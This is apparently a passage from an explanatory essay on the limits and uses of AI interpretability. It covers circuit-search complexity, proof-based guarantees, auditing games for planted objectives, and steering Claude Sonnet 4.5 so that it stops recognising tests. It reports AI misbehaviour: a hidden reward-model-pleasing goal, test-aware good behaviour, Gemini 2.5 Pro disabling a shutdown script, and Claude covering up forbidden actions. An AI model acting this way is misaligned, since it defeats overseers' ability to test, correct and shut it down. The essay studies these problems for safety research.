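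Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence is against it, since existing methods often produce conflicting results or unfaithful circuits. That evidence is fairly weak, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem. Researchers also rarely need the smallest circuit. Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit would be about as informative with 14 nodes as with 12.

Some NP-complete problems are also manageable in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that one can efficiently translate a circuit search over known inputs into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Existing SAT programs work reasonably well on many practical cases. The hardest question in the table, finding a small circuit that works on all inputs, has no such efficient translation unless Σ₂ᵖ and NP are equal.

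Researchers can prove other properties of a circuit without showing that it is the smallest. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a discovered circuit stays stable when the examples change. It also describes separate work that certifies whether a given circuit remains faithful under small changes to the input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to discover circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

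### What changed in October 2026

These NP-hardness results rule out efficient algorithms only if P ≠ NP, which has not been proved. Some other lower bounds in computer science rely on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). ETH is the assumption that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. 3-SAT is the version of SAT in which every clause has three variables.

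In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that ETH is false. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the new algorithm needs about

2^(n · log log n / √log n)

steps. For very large n, this is less than 2^(cn) for any fixed c. The improvement comes slowly, because with a million variables and logarithms to base 2, the factor log log n / √log n is still about 0.97.

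The refutation does not overturn any NP-hardness results. Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A circuit search could lose the benefit for the same reason. Earlier that month, OpenAI released proofs of hundreds of other open problems, but Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026), on the same blog, that none of them brought P versus NP closer to being settled. The new hardness results of Bassan and colleagues assume only P ≠ NP, so they are unaffected.

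The claim that limiting a network's depth doesn't make circuit search feasible relies on a different assumption, that certain problems remain hard even when some part of them, such as the depth, is small. ETH would have implied this assumption. The refutation of ETH removes one of the main arguments for the assumption but doesn't show that it is false. Any more precise claim that explaining a network takes exponential time also needs a new justification if its proof relied on ETH, though it may still be true.

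### Proofs about behaviour

If checking every input takes too long, understanding the network may allow a shorter proof of how well it performs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers that had learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no layers of neurons. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

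The researchers first worked out how the models do this. The attention head attends more strongly to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They then used this account in computer-assisted proofs that a model's accuracy is at least some value. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it requires.

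| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the model's paths and check combinations of up to three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking these combinations | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

Running every sequence requires no understanding of the model. The second proof, which relies on a fairly simple explanation of the model, is about four million times shorter and loses less than 5 percentage points of accuracy. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs used more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. A proof can therefore serve as a strict test of an explanation. It has to assume that the unexplained parts of the model harm performance as much as they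 possibly could, whereas an ordinary circuit test might fix those parts at their average values.

This strictness is also the method's main weakness. Suppose 100 unexplained parts each change a score by up to 0.01. If their effects are independent and as often positive as negative, they typically add up to about 0.1. Without knowing how they combine, a proof must allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors compound from one component to the next and can make the guarantee useless, even if the actual errors are small. Interference between features in larger models could cause the same problem.

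A proof also needs a formal statement of what the model should do, which is easy to write for "outputs the largest number" but hard for "never deceives the user." The researchers used sequences of four numbers because they could not have run every input for longer ones. Their results show that understanding a model can replace a great deal of testing, but nobody knows whether useful proofs of this kind are possible for a large language model.

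### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is investigating whether a calculation based on a network's structure can give a good estimate without proving a worst-case bound. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes a hypothetical algorithm that estimates the value of a mathematical expression using a formal "heuristic argument" about it. The paper proposes that such an algorithm should not be able to predict its own errors, since it could otherwise correct them. It also finds obstacles to building an accurate algorithm of this kind for two test problems.

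ARC has since produced a working method for a narrow case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. For example, if the input to a single ReLU neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling, with a typical error of 0.01, would take about 3,400 random inputs.

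For a whole network, the method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the activations layer by layer. It tracks averages, how neurons vary together, and some measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of these measures makes the estimate better but slower to calculate.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of fixed depth and a small enough target error, the method needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of neurons per layer. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method did better than sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

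Calculation has the greatest advantage over random sampling when events are rare. Seeing something that happens once in a billion inputs takes about a billion random trials on average, but a calculation can estimate its probability without finding an example. This could eventually help with catastrophic failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests. The main results, however, are for networks with random weights, which lack the dependencies that training introduces. The method also requires a precise description of the inputs, which is easier to give for a board game than for conversations. The calculation doesn't produce an explanation a person could read, though it might provide some of the assurance people want from one.

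### Computational irreducibility

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its result is to carry out every step. His best-known example is Rule 30, in which each cell in a row is black or white and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Starting from one black cell, the rule produces a pattern that looks largely random. Some argue that the computations of neural networks are irreducible too, so no explanation can be simpler than running the network.

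Irreducibility would limit how quickly someone could predict an exact output, but anyone who has the network can get that output by running it, usually in seconds. An explanation is more useful for general questions, and an irreducible process can still have simple general properties. In Rule 30, for example, changing one cell can't affect a cell 100 places away in fewer than 100 steps. One can prove this from the rule without calculating the pattern. Similarly, one can use the statement "without an income, no loan" to predict the decision for half of the lender's applicants without running the network on any of them.

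The work by Wu and colleagues illustrates the difference. A network with random weights has no design to discover, and there may be no shortcut for computing its individual outputs, but there is one for computing its average output. The argument also doesn't show that trained networks are irreducible. It is stronger for an AI agent that runs for a long time, because the agent's millionth action may depend on all its earlier ones. The only way to predict that action exactly might then be to run a copy of the agent in the same environment.

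### Behaviour hidden on purpose

Cryptographers have shown that, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem, someone can hide behaviour in a network that no efficient inspection will find. Some of these results rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on lattice cryptography. The *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), explains that the attack requires a quantum computer and works only on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. Against the smallest versions of the current standards, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) called it completely impractical.

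Anthropic found no better attack on the mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthened the theory behind them. Hidden behaviour that relies on unstructured lattices is therefore as hard to find as before, but behaviour that relies on structured lattices has weaker theoretical protection against quantum computers. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of ETH and run on ordinary computers. These attacks take only slightly less than exponential time, so an inspector would still have no efficient way to find the hidden behaviour.

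## What present explanations are good for

An inspector who can't find every behaviour hidden in a network may still find enough of them to prevent harm. One can therefore judge an explanation by whether it lets someone predict, fix or detect something that they otherwise could not. It should be compared with the best easier method, such as running the network on more inputs or reading what a language model writes. By this standard, one well-chosen direction in activation space may be much more useful than accurate labels for every neuron that nobody can do anything with.

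### Useful without being complete

Explanations that cover only a small part of a network are more useful for finding a fault than for proving that there is none. Suppose researchers understand a tenth of a network's parts, and a fault leaves traces in 30 parts scattered at random. The chance that they understand at least one of the 30 is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. If the fault leaves a trace in only one part, the chance is 10 per cent. Real faults aren't scattered at random, and researchers may not recognise a trace when they see it. But to prove that the network has no fault, they would have to account for every part that could contain one.

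The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has built its plans around this difference. In a 2025 post on how interpretability could contribute to AI safety, the team calls for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". For example, a model might insert a security flaw into the code that monitors it. If it did so to escape oversight, its developers need to sound the alarm, but if it was confused, they have an ordinary bug. To find out which, they need evidence about that one action, not a complete account of the model.

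An explanation can also have low coverage because its job is narrow. A linear probe tests for only one thing, but it reuses activations that the model already computes, so running it on every conversation takes very little extra compute. Google DeepMind suggests using probes as a first layer of monitoring. If a probe flags 1 per cent of a million conversations, only those 10,000 need a slower check that uses more compute.

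### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people predict a model's outputs by asking them to guess those outputs with and without it. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal did so in 2020 with five explanation methods, using film reviews and a table of personal data. In one test, participants predicted outputs for new inputs before and after studying explained examples. In another, they predicted how a change to the input would affect the output. Very few cases showed clear benefits. LIME helped with the tabular data, and a method that compares the input with similar known cases helped with altered inputs. Participants' opinions of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them, so asking users for their opinions is a poor substitute for a test.

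An explanation can make people better at one task and worse at another. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments in 2021 in which about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. People who saw the weights of a formula with only a few inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who saw the weights were worse at noticing when the formula made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information. The weights were a short and perfectly faithful explanation, so improving faithfulness would not have solved the problem.

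Language models' explanations of their own answers have a different weakness. In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict the model's answers to related questions, and found that they often did not. If a model says eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it then says they can't, the explanation was misleading, even though the first answer was right. The more convincing explanations were no more reliable. Models have improved greatly since then, but the test can still be applied to any model that explains its answers.

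### Looking for a planted objective

Safety researchers worry about a model that pursues an aim its developers don't know about, which is a problem far from predicting apartment prices. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend an exercise now called an auditing game in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Some researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and others who don't know the goal try to find it.

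In the best-known game, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model had learned to give whatever responses would supposedly score well with reward models, the programs that grade a model's outputs during training, even when users wouldn't want those responses. For example, it added chocolate to unsuitable recipes. Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed to find it.

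The result suggests that access matters, but it is weak evidence for interpretability itself. Even if access made no difference, a single failing team would be the one with restricted access a quarter of the time. The successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents about the behaviour they were looking for. If a harmful aim developed by accident, the training data might contain no such documents. A better test of interpretability would include many more teams, give them all the same data, and let only half of them see the activations.

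### When a model knows it is being tested

The clearest practical success so far involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Before the release, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend), and the measured rate had fallen to 0 per cent. According to Nanda and colleagues, this was partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

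A team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of strategy, explains that the method was very simple. The researchers compared activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" with activations on prompts about talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference while the model ran:

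a′ = a − s · (a_test − a_user)

Here a is the model's activation, a_test and a_user are the activations on the two kinds of prompt, and s sets the strength of the change. With this change, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases.

This passes the test of usefulness, because the existing evaluation had stopped working and the intervention partly repaired it. It explains almost nothing else about the model. The true rate of bad behaviour could be higher than 8 per cent, because the method only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. A strong change to the activations can also cause bad behaviour by disrupting the model, so the rate is most informative when compared with the rate under random changes of the same size. Even so, a developer who sees 8 per cent will investigate further, when they might have stopped at 0 per cent.

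Nanda and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate method, did not beat the simple subtraction, although many researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions.

Researchers can sometimes find a useful explanation without examining a model's internals. Nanda and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, although its behavior looked like a wish to survive. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This one-sentence explanation predicted the effect of changing the prompt and provided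 a fix.

Natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic find badly translated conversations in its training data. This makes a stronger case for reading activations, because the autoencoders' descriptions suggested where to look.

### Learning from networks outside language

A network trained on scientific data or on a game may have learned patterns that no person knows. Extracting such a pattern is a demanding test of an explanation, because a label based on human expectations won't be enough. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that rarely appear in human games. They kept only those that another network could learn from examples, then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four became better at solving such positions. With only four players, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the study shows that a concept can be new to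 experts and still be teachable.

In January 2026, Goodfire and the company Prima Mente reported a medical example. They studied the internals of a Prima Mente network that detects signs of Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood, and found that it relied heavily on the fragments' lengths. They could then use those lengths in a much simpler classifier. This finding is easier to verify than most claims about language models, because other scientists can check it against new patients without trusting any explanation of how the network works. They have not yet done so on a large scale, so the finding is promising but does not yet amount to an established diagnostic test.

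### Two laboratories change their aims

Cases like Sonnet 4.5 have changed what two leading laboratories work on. Nanda and colleagues announced on 1 December 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would instead look for problems whose solution would help with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It would measure progress with "proxy tasks", which resemble the problem researchers want to solve but can be attempted on today's models.

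The team gives two kinds of reason. First, models have become capable enough that researchers can now study behaviour, such as recognising tests, that they could once only speculate about. Second, the team was disappointed by sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and improved how well they reconstructed activations, but learned little about whether they would ever yield a full account of a model. It learned much more by comparing them with simpler tools on practical tasks, where the autoencoders often did worse.

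Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a method can succeed on a proxy task and still fail at the real goal. For example, a lie detector could get a perfect score by catching only models that write "I should lie now", and then miss every model that lies more carefully. They advise researchers to keep asking how a task could differ from the real goal, and to limit open-ended exploration, typically to two weeks before a first check for progress.

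A year later, Anthropic announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that his team previously aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for bad intentions that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does basic science, but at several levels of abstraction instead of only at the level of components.

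Lindsey's reasons mostly concern the demand for explanations. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model represented when it acted, and the public wants an account it can follow. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less dependable, since Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its working than earlier Claude models could. Lindsey adds that alignment training often generalizes poorly, so developers need to anticipate how a change in training will affect behavior in situations the training doesn't cover.

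The two teams differ somewhat in method. Nanda and colleagues describe Lindsey's group as following its curiosity about a strange behaviour until it understands it, and using objective tasks mainly to confirm the result. They consider the group unusually successful at this, but doubt that most researchers would do as well with so few checks.

### A ceiling or a deadline?

Neither laboratory cites a theorem as its reason, but DeepMind's team comes closer to reporting a limit. Nanda and colleagues say near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, although they can't rule out that more time and money would achieve it. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* (2025), Nanda says he sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model's messy details to give the robust guarantees some people want. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, describes the barriers as technical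 and practical.

That is an expert forecast about a practical obstacle, and the team's experience with sparse autoencoders only partly supports it. If there were a ceiling, a good measure of understanding would stop rising despite more effort. The team had no such measure in 2024. Its reconstruction scores kept rising, but the team could not tell what the rise meant. Methods have also improved since the announcement. The neuron descriptions that Goodfire tested by simulation and the decomposition of a whole small language model both appeared in 2026.

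A deadline alone can justify the change to partial explanations. Suppose a laboratory is certain that it could fully explain its models in ten years, but has to decide within two whether to deploy a dangerous one. Working on partial explanations would be sensible even though there is no theoretical limit. Anthropic's reasons fit this description well. DeepMind's reasons combine a deadline with an obstacle that looks too large for the time available.

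### The case for finishing the job

Some safety problems seem to need more than partial understanding. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* summarises the hope behind the older programme that people who knew a model's algorithm could predict what it would do in new situations, change its goals safely and audit it with high confidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 essay that developers can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying it. If they could look inside a model, he argued, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. He also pointed out that opacity keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical uses where a few mistakes could be very harmful.

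The partial method that succeeded with Sonnet 4.5 depended on the researchers guessing correctly what to look for. They could subtract the direction for being tested because they already suspected that the model recognised tests. If the good results had come from a cause nobody had imagined, the researchers would not have known which prompts to compare. A full account of the model would not require such a guess. Sparse autoencoders and similar discovery tools reduce the need to guess, but an inspector still can't tell what they have failed to find.

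A commenter on the DeepMind post objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, so researchers who must justify each project by its expected impact will tend to miss discoveries of that size. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Nanda and colleagues accept that basic science may produce the largest breakthroughs and want part of the field to pursue it, but they think too many researchers already do basic science because it is more enjoyable. Members of the team disagree about the right balance.

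*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a sharper criticism, that the new approach compares interpretability, which takes extra effort, with methods that don't require it. The work that survives is then whatever scores best on the chosen metric, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The essay recommends committing either to understanding or to the metric. The warning is fair, but the choice is less stark, because a task that rewards correct predictions about unfamiliar inputs measures both understanding and usefulness. Gao and colleagues, for example, used the circuit for nested lists to predict two mistakes that their model went on to make.

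Researchers attempting full reverse-engineering also have an advantage over other scientists because they can read every number in a network, whereas biologists, as Hyperdimensional observes, have to work hard for their measurements. The same essay compares the present situation to the age of steam, when people built working engines before thermodynamics explained them. The comparison is a reason for patience more than confidence, since nobody knew beforehand that heat engines would obey a few simple laws.

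### Is understanding falling behind?

In June 2026, Horvitz and West argued that people's understanding of AI is falling behind its capabilities. Many researchers would agree, but the claim is hard to test because understanding and capabilities have no common unit. Benchmarks measure capabilities, while estimates of understanding vary widely. Jacob Hilton estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability* gives less than 5 per cent of their computations. These bounds differ by a factor of 500, and neither comes with an agreed way of counting what there is to understand.

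Even with an agreed unit, researchers would have to choose between measuring an absolute amount and a share. Suppose the number of tasks a model can do doubles every year, while the number whose mechanism researchers can explain grows by half. The number explained then grows quickly, but the explained share falls by a quarter each year, to 42 per cent of its starting value after three years.

Repeated auditing games would give a better measure. Researchers could plant comparable faults in each new generation of models and record how many auditors find with a fixed budget. They could also ask people to predict each generation's behaviour in a fixed set of unfamiliar situations, using the best available explanations, and track whether accuracy rises or falls. Both tests should include a comparison group without access to the model's internals, to show how much the explanations help.

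AISI and OpenAI both report that models are becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning. This supports Horvitz and West on one source of understanding, but it doesn't show that understanding as a whole is shrinking, because tools that read activations have improved over the same period.

### The goal for 2027

In 2025, Amodei said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. By early December 2026, laboratories were using interpretability as part of how they examined their models, but it could not yet reliably detect most problems on its own.

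OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three ways of judging a model by what it does: fixed tests for known problems, observation of models in training and in use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. But on 16 November 2026, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to analyse its models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training.

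It is also unclear how anyone could tell that the goal of detecting most problems had been met, because that requires knowing how many there are, including those nobody has found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches, and a similar calculation would work here. Suppose behavioural tests find 40 problems in a model, interpretability finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Interpretability has then found half of the problems that behavioural tests found. If the two methods are independent, it finds about half of all problems, so there are about 60 in total. Together the methods have found 50, which leaves about 10 unknown.

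The estimate relies on the two methods missing problems independently, which they may not do. If a problem is subtle enough for one method to miss, the other may miss it too, and then the estimate will be too low. Google DeepMind values interpretability partly because its errors differ from those of other methods, which would make such estimates more trustworthy. But a model that deliberately conceals a behaviour could hide it from both methods.

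Forecasts about the field have been unreliable. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how high hopes in 2023 gave way to confusion in 2024 and 2025, and how the field then became exciting again, though no single technique promised to do everything. Cammarata's essay has raised hopes again, but Mowshowitz sees no evidence in it that the field's main problem is about to be solved. Much of this disagreement depends on how much of the work machines can take over.

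### When machines write and read the explanations

So far, explanations have been intended for people. If AI systems read them too, some obstacles become much smaller. A computer can load in seconds weights that would take a person years to read, and AI agents could examine every entry in a list of active neurons far too long for an engineer. Google DeepMind wants researchers to start automating their work now so that they can keep up if AI research speeds up. It suggests using agents to investigate suspicious behaviour by running experiments on the model, which would be expensive but cheaper than using human investigators.

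The person who receives the conclusion of this process has to decide whether to trust it, and there are good reasons not to. Systems that put activations into words can produce made-up claims, and *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which words. An explainer built from the same model as its subject may share its blind spots. If the explainer is itself a network that nobody understands, using it only shifts the original problem to the explainer.

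Checking an explanation is often much easier than finding it. An explainer may need a month of computation to work out how a model reaches its decisions, but a person can then choose 300 interventions at random, ask the explainer to predict their results, and carry them out to check. If the explanation predicts the wrong result for 1 per cent of possible interventions, the chance that all 300 predictions are right is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The person doesn't have to trust the explainer or follow its reasoning, as long as it can't influence which interventions they choose.

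Random checks are much weaker against rare behaviour. If a hidden trigger occurs in one input in a billion, 300 tests will almost certainly miss it, and an explainer could leave it out without being caught. Inspectors could mix models with planted triggers among ordinary ones and count how many of the triggers the explainer reports. But Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test, and an AI explainer might also be more honest about a trigger if it can tell that inspectors planted it. Using several explainers from different developers would help, provided they don't all make the same mistakes.

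Having machines read explanations also meets some people's needs better than others'. An engineer may be satisfied with a tool that finds and repairs a fault, even if nobody understands the details. A rejected loan applicant needs a reason they can act on, and a court needs one it can examine. Neither has to read the whole explanation to get that reason. A machine could search an explanation of the lender's model that is too long for any person to read, and report what would have changed the decision. Running the model again with that change would show whether the report was right.
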